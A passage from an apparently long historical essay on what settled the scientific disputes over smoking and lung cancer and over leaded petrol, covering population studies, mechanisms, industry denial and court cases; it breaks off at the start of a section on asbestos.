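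Within two and a half years 789 of the doctors in the study had died, only 36 of them from lung cancer, but the death rate from lung cancer rose with the amount smoked, roughly as expected from the hospital interviews. The American Cancer Society ran a much larger study of 190,000 men, nearly 5,000 of whom died within two years. Its principal investigator, Cuyler Hammond, had told Doll that he started it to disprove the link, but he found that he had been wrong and admitted it.

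Hammond is probably the clearest example in the dispute of a sceptic who changed his mind because of statistics alone. He designed a study that could have confirmed his prediction, but got the opposite result.

### The mice and the "Frank Statement"

In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger painted tar from cigarette smoke onto the shaved backs of mice, and about 44% of the animals developed skin cancer. Other researchers had done similar experiments before. Angel Roffo, an Argentine cancer researcher, had produced tumours on rabbits with tobacco tar in 1931, according to Proctor's *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link*. But *Life* gave the 1953 experiment several pages, *Time* quoted Graham as saying the case was proved beyond any doubt, and the share prices of American cigarette companies fell sharply.

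On 14 December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies, except Liggett, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. It first discussed the experiments on mice, then argued that the statistics from population studies could be used just as well against many other features of modern life. The companies also promised to pay for research, and they kept calling for more of it for decades.

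The mouse experiment set off the companies' campaign, although five population studies had appeared in 1950. The experiment was an intervention, but on the skin of mice rather than on human lungs. Most specialists would have said they learned less about smokers from it than from the hospital studies. But the companies were worried about customers and investors, who could understand a photograph of a mouse with a tumour more easily than an odds ratio.

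It is hard to say how much the mouse experiments in particular influenced the public. American cigarette consumption fell by 6% in 1954, according to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*, but Hammond's first results also came out that year. The fall was temporary. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 41% of Americans said smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer.

The tobacco companies' own researchers were easier to convince. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, wrote a confidential survey of the research for the firm's managers. He reported that clinical data were confirming the link between smoking and lung cancer and that animal studies seemed to indicate carcinogens in tobacco. That summer the American Tobacco Company paid for secret animal tests to find out whether the tobacco or the cigarette paper was to blame, and the tests implicated the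 tobacco. Proctor concludes that by the mid-1950s the companies privately shared the scientific consensus.

### Damaged cells and chemicals in the smoke

Laboratory researchers meanwhile worked out parts of how smoking causes lung cancer. The airways are lined with cilia, tiny hairs that sweep dirt out of the lungs. Pathologists had noticed in the 1930s that smoke stops cilia from moving, and in 1956 Anderson Hilding reported that smokers' cilia were failing where lung cancers most often start. Chemists had already found cancer-causing substances in the smoke. Researchers at the tobacco company Brown and Williamson identified one, benzo[a]pyrene, in 1952, and in 1961 the research director of Philip Morris wrote that carcinogens were present in nearly every class of compound in cigarette smoke.

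The most thorough work on human tissue came from Oscar Auerbach, a pathologist at a veterans' hospital in New Jersey. Auerbach and colleagues cut the airways of dead men into about 200 sections each and examined them under a microscope. Critics of their first results, from 117 men, said that they had mistaken harmless changes for early cancer. Auerbach's team decided that there was something in this. They had even recorded "early cancer" in the airways of several children. So they began again with clearer definitions and 402 men, and counted the sections with the most serious damage short of invasive cancer, where every cell looked abnormal and the cilia had gone:

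| Men | Sections with the most serious damage |
|---|---|
| Never smoked regularly | None |
| Light smokers | Very few |
| 1–2 packs a day | 4.3% |
| 2 or more packs a day | 11.4% |
| Died of lung cancer | 15.0% |

The smokers and non-smokers in Auerbach's study may have differed in ways other than smoking, a weakness it shares with other such comparisons. Charles Platz, a pathologist who appeared for the tobacco company in the McTear case, accepted the figures but objected that nobody had checked whether the men also differed in diet, poverty or exposure to poison gas during the First World War. The objection is reasonable, though it isn't obvious why gas or poverty would make the figures rise so steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked.

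By about 1960, scientists knew that smoke contained carcinogens, that it disabled the system that clears the lungs, and that the airways of heavy smokers were full of abnormal cells. They did not know which chemical did the damage or what it did inside the cell.

### Fisher's objection

R. A. Fisher raised the most serious scientific objection, because he could make it without disputing any of the population data. He suggested that people might inherit both a liking for cigarettes and a tendency to get lung cancer. He supported this with studies in which identical twins were more alike in their smoking than fraternal twins. The tobacco industry publicised the idea.

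The twin data showed that genes affect smoking, but not that the same genes affect the lungs. A gene that affected both also could not explain why lung cancer deaths rose fifteenfold in 25 years, since a population's genes do not change that fast. Fisher would have needed another unknown cause for the rise, as well as a gene strong enough to satisfy Cornfield's inequality. In 2008 geneticists did find a variant associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer, so Fisher's idea was not absurd. But each copy raises the risk of lung cancer by only about 30%, far too little to satisfy the inequality.

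Fisher had a better point about inhaling. In the 1950 data, smokers with lung cancer reported inhaling less often than smokers without it, and Fisher remarked that if smoking caused the disease, inhaling must help to prevent it. Doll replied with a mechanism in which droplets of smoke swell in warm, damp air, so deeply inhaled smoke might settle far down in the lungs instead of in the large airways, where most lung cancers start. When Doll and Hill divided a larger set of cases by the tumour's position in the lung, inhalers had fewer cancers in the large airways and more at the edges. The explanation came after the awkward result, which is usually a bad sign, but it led to a new prediction about tumour position that held.

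Berkson was troubled that smokers died more often of so many different diseases, and suspected that something was wrong with the method or with the kind of people who smoke. Doll pointed out that heavy smokers' relative risks varied widely, from 24 for lung cancer to almost exactly 1 for some other diseases, and that smoke contains thousands of chemicals that could do different kinds of harm.

A randomised trial would have been the best test of Fisher's idea. Michael Lewis, another of the company's witnesses in the McTear case, cited a large American trial that randomly assigned men at high risk of heart disease to a programme that included help with giving up smoking. The programme did not reduce deaths from lung cancer. But the men in both groups could still choose whether to smoke. Some in the programme carried on smoking and some of the others gave up, so the trial could have missed even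 a large effect of smoking.

Fisher died in 1962. Doll testified that, according to Fisher's former student Walter Bodmer, Fisher admitted shortly before his death that he had been wrong and said he intended to publish a statement. This account is second-hand, and no such statement appeared.

### The reports of 1962 and 1964

In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for British hospital doctors, published *Smoking and Health*. Its committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, relying mainly on the population studies and treating the laboratory findings as support. It asked the government to restrict tobacco advertising and raise the tax on cigarettes.

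The committee that reported to the American Surgeon General in 1964 had only one epidemiologist and one statistician among its ten members, and most of the others were medical scientists who worked with patients or in laboratories. They had 24 case-control studies of lung cancer, all of which found a link, and seven cohort studies, in which smokers died of the disease on average 10.8 times as often as non-smokers. They also considered three other cancers, and the differences between their verdicts help to show what persuaded them. The figures come from Parascandola and colleagues:

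| Cancer | Average relative risk in cohort studies | Animal experiments | Damaged tissue in smokers | Did smoking cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 10.8 | Failed in lungs and windpipes | Yes | Yes, in men |
| Larynx | 5.4 | None | Yes | Yes, in men |
| Oesophagus | 3.4 | None | Not mentioned | Not established |
| Bladder | 1.9 | Inconsistent | Not mentioned | Not established |

Animal experiments clearly weren't necessary, since the committee blamed smoking for cancer of the larynx without any. The size of the risk could explain the committee's decisions, but so could evidence of damaged human tissue, which it cited for the two cancers it accepted and not for the two it didn't. Both explanations also fit the decision in 1982, when a later Surgeon General's report added cancer of the oesophagus to the list. By then pathologists had examined tissue from 1,268 men and found abnormal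 cells much more often in smokers, although the population evidence had improved as well. For the bladder there was still no reliable tissue study, and the risk was still small. With so few cancers to compare, nobody can separate the influence of the tissue evidence from that of the size of the risk. Parascandola and colleagues conclude that both the strength of the link and its fit with other knowledge, including biology, mattered.

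Ordinary doctors were much slower than specialists to accept that smoking caused lung cancer. In a 1960 poll for the American Cancer Society, only a third of American doctors agreed that smoking was "a major cause" of the disease, three years after the study group from the cancer and heart organisations had declared the matter proved. Some may have objected to the word "major" but would have agreed that smoking was a cause. Still, most were not convinced, even though they had medical training and could have read about the population studies, the mouse experiments and Auerbach's first results. In the same poll, 43% said they smoked regularly, which probably added to their doubts. Many had also trained when medicine relied on laboratory work and bedside observation, and few had any reason to follow arguments between statisticians.

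### How a chemical in smoke damages p53

The p53 gene normally stops a cell with damaged DNA from dividing. Roughly 60% of lung cancers have a mutation in this gene, and the mutations cluster at a few places, often called hotspots. Cancer researchers wanted to know why the mutations cluster there.

Benzo[a]pyrene is not very reactive when it enters the body, but enzymes that help the body excrete it turn it into a compound called BPDE. BPDE sticks to DNA, mostly at guanine, the letter G in the genetic code. If the cell copies its DNA before repairing the damage, it may put a T where the G was. Denissenko and colleagues applied BPDE to human cells, including airway lining cells, and found that it stuck to the p53 gene most strongly at the main mutation hotspots for lung cancer. They described this as "a direct link" between a particular carcinogen in smoke and the mutations in human tumours.

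The match looks like a fingerprint, a pattern that one cause would produce and other proposed causes would not, but critics disputed that it was so specific. Some argued that mutations might arise by chance anywhere in the gene, and that those at the hotspots might be common in tumours only because they help a cell multiply. Others said the data did not show that the pattern was peculiar to smokers. Jeffrey Idle, an expert for Imperial Tobacco in the McTear case, added that by-products of the body's own use of oxygen can also change G to T.

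The experiment rules out part of this criticism. BPDE bound to the hotspots in ordinary cells before any tumour had begun to grow, so competition between tumour cells cannot explain the pattern. But the critics were right that a gene map cannot identify cigarettes by itself. Coal smoke and exhaust fumes, which Doll had originally suspected, also contain benzo[a]pyrene, so scientists still needed the population studies to tell which source was responsible.

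The tobacco companies had been following p53 research closely before 1996. Bitton and colleagues, writing in the *Lancet* in 2005, searched the industry's internal documents and found that company scientists then did their own research, which appeared to cast doubt on the link between smoking and p53 mutations. A journal published some of this work without making the authors' industry ties clear, and one of the journal's editors also had ties to the industry. Bitton and colleagues thought the industry had responded in much the same way to the earlier population studies.

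### Did the mechanism end the denial?

Pérez-González (2019), in *Mechanisms and science denialism*, argues that describing the mechanism by which smoking causes lung cancer settled the dispute, or at least did much to settle it. On this account, the scientific explanation for the rise in lung cancer was statistical from the mid-1950s to the 1990s. The industry could therefore say that statistics do not prove a cause, and it could promote rival explanations, such as air pollution or a smoking gene, that also had statistical support. Once scientists could describe the mechanism, the industry could no longer object that the evidence was only statistical, and the rival explanations lacked a comparable mechanism. The companies then stopped denying that smoking causes lung cancer and began to argue in court that everybody had always known the risks.

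This is a sensible account of why a mechanism ought to be harder to dismiss. The historical evidence for it is mostly that one event came soon after another, and a good deal else was going on at the time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Internal documents from Brown and Williamson reach the press; Mississippi becomes the first state to sue the companies for the cost of treating smokers |
| March 1996 | Liggett, the smallest of the big companies, breaks with the others and settles with five states |
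| October 1996 | Denissenko and colleagues publish the p53 finding |
| March 1997 | Liggett settles with 22 states, admits that smoking causes lung cancer and agrees to hand over documents |
| November 1998 | The largest companies settle with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years |
| October 1999 | Philip Morris acknowledges on its website the medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer |

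Liggett settled seven months before the p53 paper appeared. It was a small firm that the lawsuits could have ruined, so it had an obvious motive to settle first. For the other companies, the documents showed that their own scientists had accepted the danger decades earlier, so continued denial made them look dishonest as well as wrong. The states were also suing over the cost of treating whole populations of smokers. Population statistics were the natural evidence for these claims because the states didn't have to show whose cancer came from cigarettes.

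The companies' private opinions are an even bigger difficulty for the argument. If their researchers already believed in the 1950s that cigarettes caused cancer, the companies were not waiting for better proof. Pérez-González could answer that the public's beliefs mattered more than the companies', and that denial stopped being useful when the public could no longer believe it. But much of the public had stopped believing it long before. In 1973 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, tested one of its own films on an audience and found that 74.9% agreed that smoking causes lung cancer before watching and 57.1% agreed afterwards. Although the film changed many viewers' minds, the first figure suggests that much of the public did not need a molecular explanation to accept that smoking causes lung cancer.

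The earlier explanation included mechanism as well as statistics. By 1961, Hilding, Auerbach and the chemists had found several of the steps by which smoking causes lung cancer, but the companies went on denying the link for more than thirty years.

Imperial Tobacco in Britain had access to the same science as the American companies but faced no lawsuits from American states. *Smoking may or may not kill*, a news report from the McTear trial, records its chief executive telling the court, some seven years after the p53 finding, that a statistical association does not establish cause and effect and that Imperial did not know whether smoking caused lung cancer. By then, as lawyers put to Platz at the same trial, every American cigarette company accepted that smoking could cause the disease. One company in the middle of a lawsuit is weak evidence, but Imperial's testimony suggests that the discovery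 of a mechanism had not made denial useless.

Imperial's experts also showed that an opponent can challenge a mechanism without a complete rival explanation. Idle testified that scientists still disagreed about how cancer in general starts, and described competing theories about single mutations, missing chromosomes and damage from oxygen. Arnold Cohen, a toxicologist, had reviewed 57 studies in which animals were exposed to cigarette smoke, and said that none had shown a statistically significant increase in squamous cell carcinoma of the lung, the cancer at issue in the case. Each finding about a mechanism leaves some deeper step unexplained, and a determined opponent can then demand an explanation of that step.

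The lawsuits and the documents therefore explain the companies' change of position better than the p53 finding. The finding may have helped by removing one of their better arguments in court, but there is little direct evidence that it did.

### One man's cancer

Alfred McTear, a Scottish man who at one time smoked 60 cigarettes a day, died of lung cancer in 1993 at 48. His widow, Margaret, continued his claim against Imperial. The trial lasted 42 days, and the judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, took another 15 months to write a 1,121-page judgment. According to the Law Gazette, he ruled that the case failed "on every issue".

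One issue was whether smoking can cause lung cancer at all. Nimmo Smith held that Margaret McTear had not proved that it can, even though Doll had explained the evidence in court. The judge ruled only on what the two sides had put before him. vLex's *McTear v Imperial Tobacco Ltd* (2005) records that he considered it a fundamental defect that her lawyers had not presented the original population studies. Tobacco Control Laws' *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco Ltd* overstates this as a ruling that there is no causal connection.

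In *Scottish court dismisses a historic smoker's suit*, Friedman and Daynard criticise the judge for trusting the tobacco company's paid expert witnesses while doubting the widow's, partly because hers had worked without pay. They contrast the case with *United States v. Philip Morris*, in which an American court relied largely on tobacco companies' internal documents to find that the companies had engaged in racketeering.

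Nimmo Smith also held that epidemiology cannot establish the cause of disease in an individual, and this part of the ruling raises a more general problem. Suppose that a relative risk of *R* is entirely due to the exposure. Then out of every *R* cases among exposed people, one would have happened anyway and *R* − 1 would not. The share of cases due to the exposure is therefore:

(*R* − 1) / *R*

When *R* is 2, the share is half. Civil courts in Britain decide whether something is more likely than not, so some lawyers treat a relative risk above 2 as the dividing line. The Royal Statistical Society describes an English case from 2002 about a contraceptive pill and blood clots. The judge settled on a relative risk of 1.7, which gives a share of 41%, and the claim failed. For the British doctors who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, the relative risk was about 25, so the share would be 96%.

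Alex Broadbent argues in *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* that a relative risk above 2 from good studies can be enough to prove causation in an individual case if there is no other evidence, but that a relative risk below 2 does not disprove it. The formula for the share of cases caused by smoking counts only the extra cases. Smoking may also have caused some of the cancers that would have happened anyway, perhaps by making them start earlier, so the true share may be higher.

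Nimmo Smith objected, correctly, that a court can't tell from a group figure which members of the group it applies to. But evidence of a mechanism seldom provides certainty about one person either, and it would not have done so in McTear's case. Platz examined a slide of McTear's tumour in court and said that nobody could tell from it what had caused the disease, because this kind of cancer looks the same in smokers and non-smokers. Even a mutation at one of the p53 hotspots would only have made smoking a more likely cause, since non-smokers can have those mutations too.

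The UK Supreme Court was later more willing to accept statistical evidence in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), a case about asbestos. Lord Phillips said that where medicine has not yet found the mechanism, epidemiology may allow a court to conclude that an exposure probably caused a particular person's illness. He quoted an earlier Scottish judge, Lord Prosser, who had explained why expert witnesses and courts often misunderstand each other. A scientist who thinks something is slightly more likely than not will do more research, but a civil court has to treat it as proved.

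## What settled the dispute over lead in petrol?

Statistics, especially measurements of lead in people's blood, did the most to settle the scientific dispute over leaded petrol. But Americans had already begun to use less leaded petrol because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to clean up exhaust. In this dispute the industry had the more detailed account of what happens in the body, and that account helped the industry for about forty years.

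### The refinery deaths and the 1925 conference

In the early 1920s, fuel burned too fast and made a knocking sound if an engine compressed it very far. Thomas Midgley and colleagues at General Motors found that a liquid called tetraethyl lead stopped the knock, and petrol containing it went on sale in February 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold the additive through a joint company, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation.

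In October 1924 five workers died within days at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Only 49 people worked in the unit, according to *A 'Gift of God'?*, a history of the controversy (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985). New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol. A supervisor told reporters that the men had probably gone insane from overwork, but few people doubted that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill. The dispute was about whether the small amounts of lead in car exhaust could slowly poison everyone else.

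The federal Bureau of Mines had been testing exhaust on animals with money from General Motors, under a contract that let the Ethyl company approve the Bureau's findings before they were published. The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau announced that it saw no danger to the public. Many scientists distrusted the study, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington.

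The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) record an argument over whether to require proof that leaded petrol was harmful or proof that it was safe. Frank Howard, speaking for the companies, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petrol, and said that only proof of harm could justify giving it up. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who advised the industry, promised that sales would stop at once if anyone showed an actual hazard. Joseph Aub, who studied lead poisoning at Harvard, estimated that leaded petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of lead across the country every year, and thought somebody should first prove that this was safe.

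Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, tried to calculate the danger. He had measured about 1 part of carbon monoxide in 10,000 parts of air in New York's streets, and he estimated that exhaust from leaded petrol would contain 1 milligram of lead for every 0.8 litres of carbon monoxide. Someone breathing 4,500 litres of street air in ten hours would inhale 0.45 litres of carbon monoxide, and so about half a milligram of lead. By one estimate, 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning eventually. Henderson's argument covered only the first step of the mechanism, from exhaust pipe to lung, and his figure was probably too high. Kehoe later estimated that Americans inhaled no more than about 0.09 milligrams of lead a day.

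The Ethyl company suspended sales while a committee of seven scientists investigated. They examined 252 men in Ohio, including 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol. In *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its sale and use. A study of 134 exposed men over about two years could rule out an epidemic of obvious poisoning, but not slow or subtle effects. The committee acknowledged this, warning that longer experience might reveal chronic disease, and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not continue the investigation, and the industry paid for the later research, much of which Kehoe carried out.

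### Kehoe's threshold

*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) traces the industry's voluntary self-regulation to Kehoe's 1925 position that companies could go on selling until critics produced hard evidence of harm. This was difficult for critics to do because the industry controlled nearly all the research money.

Kehoe had more to offer than a demand for proof. *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease*, a set of lectures that Kehoe (1961) gave in 1960, describes thirty years of careful laboratory work. His argument went roughly like this:

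- Lead is natural. He had found it in soil from remote parts of Mexico, in sea water and in coral.
- The body gets rid of it. Ten healthy adults lived under observation while his staff analysed duplicates of their meals and collected their excreta, in some cases for years. They took in an average of 0.21 milligrams of lead a day in food and drink, and passed 0.22 milligrams in their faeces and about 0.03 in their urine.
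- It does harm only above a threshold. Kehoe had seen no case of poisoning from ordinary lead compounds, even a mild one, in anyone with less than about 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood.

Much of this mechanistic evidence was sound. It described how lead moves through the body, but Kehoe used it to draw conclusions about safety. If intake equals output, the amount of lead in the body stays constant, but that amount may still be harmful.

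The threshold had a similar weakness, because it marked the point at which a doctor could recognise lead poisoning. David Edsall, a Harvard dean, had told the 1925 conference that lead gives many more people vague ill health than colic or paralysis, and that doctors easily miss the vague cases. Kehoe conceded in 1960 that later research might find toxic effects that nobody could yet detect.

Kehoe's comparison groups were a problem from the start. In 1925 he reported finding lead in men from Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody sold leaded petrol. Aub replied that normal people had no lead in their excreta, and Edsall thought the samples must be contaminated or the men exposed in a way Kehoe had overlooked. Kehoe next went to a Mexican village and found lead there too, but, as Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, the villagers ate from lead-glazed dishes. Kehoe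 was right that ordinary Americans carried lead in their bodies, but he had not shown that people always had.

### Patterson's distinction between typical and natural

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came to the subject by accident. He was using lead isotopes, forms of the element with slightly different masses, to measure the age of the Earth, and stray lead kept getting into his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water to keep it out, and realised that other scientists' measurements, including Kehoe's, probably included lead from their own equipment.

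In 1965 he argued that people had confused typical levels of lead with natural ones. These are his estimates of how much lead a person absorbs, from Caltech's *Lead – Dangerous Pollution* (1965):

| Source | Natural (micrograms a day) | Typical in 1965 (micrograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| City air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Tobacco, 1½ packs of cigarettes | – | 10 |

Patterson estimated the average American's blood lead at about 25 micrograms per 100 grams, perhaps 100 times the natural level and about a third of Kehoe's threshold. He could not yet measure the natural level directly, so he inferred it from how chemically related metals, such as calcium and barium, occur in rocks and in the body.

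Patterson's evidence about the source of the lead was firmer. The lead in Los Angeles air, in petrol from San Diego and in snow high on an isolated mountain had the same mixture of isotopes, while lead that had settled on the seabed off California in prehistoric times had a different one. The shared mixture was characteristic of modern industrial lead, which counted against natural dust as the source of the lead in the snow. Patterson's later measurements of old Greenland ice and of bodies buried before the Iron Age supported his low estimates.

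Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that readers could see its faults. He accepted that people had changed the chemistry of their surroundings, but thought the body had coped with the extra lead. Patterson replied that a few thousand years was far too short for people to have evolved a tolerance. Needleman, who was on Patterson's side of the dispute, reports that Patterson then lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

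At a Senate hearing in 1966, Edmund Muskie asked Kehoe whether doctors agreed that lead did no harm below the level of poisoning. Kehoe doubted that many would be as certain as he was, but said he had more experience in the field "than anyone else alive."

Patterson had refuted the argument that typical lead levels must be safe because they are natural, but he had not shown that they were harmful. A level 100 times the natural one could still be harmless, so someone still had to look for evidence of harm.

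### Catalytic converters and a court ruling

Regulators acted before anyone had found the mechanism by which lead causes harm. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive either because it endangered health or because it damaged pollution controls. The EPA restricted lead on both grounds.

The damage to pollution controls was the simpler case. Carmakers planned to meet new limits on other pollutants with catalytic converters, in which exhaust gases react on a metal surface. Lead coats the metal and stops the reactions. Companies could test this on an engine, so nobody needed a population study to establish it. The EPA required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974, in time for the 1975 cars, and the federal appeals court in Washington largely upheld the rule.

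The EPA's other rule was based on health and applied to leaded petrol as well. The agency issued it in 1973 to gradually cut the average lead content of all petrol to 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979. Ethyl and other companies sued, and a three-judge panel of the same appeals court struck the rule down. In 1976 the full court reversed that decision by five votes to four.

The law applied to additives that "will endanger" public health. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the majority held that danger means a risk of harm, so the agency could act before the harm happened. When a law is meant to prevent harm and the science is uncertain, the judges wrote, "we will not demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect." The EPA still had to have evidence and explain its reasoning, but it could rely on suspicion and incomplete data to reach conclusions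 that a scientist might not yet treat as established. Judge Wilkey, dissenting, thought the agency had to show that lead from cars caused measurable harm by itself, apart from lead in food or paint.

Bradford Hill had argued in 1965 that the amount of proof required should depend on the action proposed, and the majority in effect applied this principle to a statute. Their decision relieved critics of part of the burden of proof that Kehoe had placed on them in 1925. It did not resolve the scientific questions, and a court with one different member might have ruled differently.

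Catalytic converters mattered at least as much in the 1970s. They put unleaded petrol on sale across the country and split the industries that had jointly defended lead. General Motors, which had introduced the additive, now needed fuel without it. But only new cars had converters, so the government still needed the health evidence to justify reducing the lead in petrol for older cars.

### Children's teeth and IQ

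Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, wanted to know whether lead harmed children who had never seemed ill. A blood test shows mainly recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so he collected milk teeth that schoolchildren near Boston had shed. *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead Levels* (Needleman and colleagues, 1979) compared 58 children who had a lot of lead in their teeth with 100 who had little. The average IQ was 102.1 in the high-lead group and 106.6 in the low-lead group.

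The high-lead children also did worse on tests of attention and processing speech. Teachers rated them markedly worse on nine of 11 aspects of classroom behaviour, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. Needleman's team examined 39 other variables and found that none explained the differences in test scores.

Nobody could notice a loss of 4.5 IQ points in a single child, but it matters across a population. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70. If everyone's score fell by 4.5 points, that share would nearly double, to about 4.5%.

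Confounding can also easily produce a small difference. Poor families often live in older, more polluted housing, and poverty can lower test scores in other ways. Lower ability could also increase lead exposure, if less able children put more dust and paint in their mouths. In 1983 an expert panel advising the EPA decided that Needleman's results neither supported nor refuted the claim that low exposure harms children's minds. He reanalysed the data, and by 1986 the EPA had accepted the finding.

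In 1991 two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Both had been expert witnesses for the defendants in a lawsuit over lead pollution in which Needleman advised the government. The University of Pittsburgh, where he worked, held a public hearing and cleared him in 1992, and federal investigators also found no misconduct. The investigations did find errors in the paper's account of how he had selected the children. By then other groups had found similar effects in other children, so the case against lead no longer depended on his study.

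### The fall in Americans' blood lead

A US national health survey happened to test the blood of 9,933 people between 1976 and 1980, while unleaded petrol was replacing leaded. Average blood lead fell by 36.7%, from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre, with drops at all ages, in all races and in both sexes. Analysts at the CDC, the federal public health agency, ruled out laboratory error, chance, and differences in the season of sampling or in people's region or income as causes of the drop. Over the same period the lead in American petrol fell by about half, according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects material on past disputes over regulation.

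Kehoe had told the Senate that there was not the slightest evidence that motorists took in more lead from the air than they had in 1937. If petrol added so little to the lead people took in, removing lead from it should hardly have changed the amount in their blood.

These figures came close to intervention evidence. Most people who used unleaded petrol did so because their new car required it, not because they were healthier or more careful, as the British doctors who gave up smoking may have been. The fall also extended to people who had no car. A confounder would have had to change nationwide in the same four years. Less lead in food was one possibility, though the researchers thought changes in diet or paint were unlikely to explain the trend.

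### The Turin experiment

European scientists tested the link between lead in petrol and lead in blood more directly. In the Isotopic Lead Experiment, which Facchetti (1995) describes, they arranged for petrol in the region around Turin to contain lead from Broken Hill, an Australian mine whose lead has an unusual mixture of isotopes. They added no extra lead to the petrol, but the isotopes distinguished its lead from lead from other sources, so they could look for it in people's blood.

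Suppose that switching the lead changes the ratio of two isotopes in petrol by 0.10. If all the lead in blood came from petrol, the ratio in blood would eventually change by 0.10 too. A change of 0.03 would mean that about 30% came from petrol. This was roughly the result in Turin, where the Broken Hill lead was in use from 1977 to 1979, according to LEAD Action News, an Australian newsletter.

The American figures suggest that petrol supplied a larger share of the lead in blood than the Turin estimate, though either share was too large for the industry to dismiss. Blood lead fell by 37% when the lead in petrol was halved, so if nothing else changed, petrol had supplied about 74% of it. Other sources were probably shrinking in America at the same time, which would make that estimate too high. The Turin estimate may be too low, because people there also ate food from other regions, which carried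 lead from unlabelled petrol.

The experiment traced lead only as far as the bloodstream. For evidence that it then did harm, regulators still relied on comparisons between children.

### What the 1985 phase-down relied on

By the early 1980s the government had statistics supporting both parts of the argument, that petrol put lead into people's blood and that children with more lead in their bodies did worse. In 1982 the EPA tightened its limits, and some small refiners sued. Judge Patricia Wald, who wrote the court's opinion in 1983, thought the evidence would have justified banning lead from petrol entirely.

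In March 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 by the start of 1986. It supported the decision with a cost-benefit analysis, which used the survey data to predict how many children's blood lead would fall. These were its main estimates for 1986:

| Effect of the rule | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cost to refiners | 608 |
| Lower car maintenance costs | 914 |
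| Better health for children | 600 |
| Less pollution of other kinds | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |

The analysis also valued lower blood pressure in adults at nearly $5.9 billion, but the research was new and the EPA did not base its decision on it. Even without that sum, the benefits were about three times the cost. Keeping corrosive lead compounds out of engines and exhausts would have saved enough on maintenance alone to cover the refiners' costs. Part of the reduction in other pollution would have come from protecting catalytic converters, which some drivers were ruining by putting cheaper leaded petrol into cars that needed unleaded.

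This makes it hard to say how much the health evidence achieved alone. The evidence gave the EPA a legal basis and a reason for urgency, but the rule would have looked worthwhile even to an economist who doubted everything in Needleman's paper. The analysis also depended on the survey for its estimate of how far blood lead would fall for each ton of lead removed from petrol.

### The last leaded petrol, and what lead does to the brain

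The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, although some small aircraft still use leaded fuel. The levels of lead that people once thought normal now look very high:

| | Micrograms of lead per 100 grams or per decilitre of blood |
|---|---|
| Kehoe's threshold for poisoning, 1960 | 80 |
| Patterson's figure for the average American, 1965 | 25 |
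| US average, February 1976 | 15.8 |
| US average, February 1980 | 10.0 |
| US average, 1991 | 2.8 |

The CDC credited the later fall in blood lead mainly to the removal of lead from petrol and other sources. The European Environment Agency reports links between lead and nervous system damage at 5 micrograms per decilitre or less, and says there appears to be no safe level for the developing brain. Lanphear (2017) uses IQ data to argue that the first few micrograms do the most damage and that each further microgram lowers a child's IQ by less. Kehoe's threshold implied almost the opposite, that the first 80 micrograms would do no harm.

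Scientists now know a fair amount about how lead harms the brain. Nerve cells use calcium ions to control the release of chemical messengers. Lead ions resemble calcium ions, so they can enter the cells through calcium channels and disrupt the signals. Lead also blocks the NMDA receptor, a protein that helps the brain strengthen connections during learning. Laboratory evidence for that effect appeared around 1990, several years after the EPA ordered the removal of nearly all lead from American petrol. Researchers still do not know how much each effect contributes to a child's lower IQ.

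## What settled the dispute over asbestos?

Doctors established that asbestos causes scarred lungs, lung cancer and a rare tumour called mesothelioma by examining workers, counting deaths and asking patients where they had lived. Nobody could then explain how the fibres caused cancer. Researchers later worked out much of the explanation, which gave producers of one kind of asbestos a new defence. An American ban still failed in 1991, but by then the argument was mostly about cost.

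Asbestos is a trade name for several minerals that split into fine, flexible fibres and resist heat. Most asbestos used has been chrysotile, or white asbestos, a magnesium silicate with curly fibres. The other commercial types, mainly crocidolite (blue) and amosite (brown), are amphiboles, which have straight, needle-like fibres.

### Scarred lungs in the textile mills

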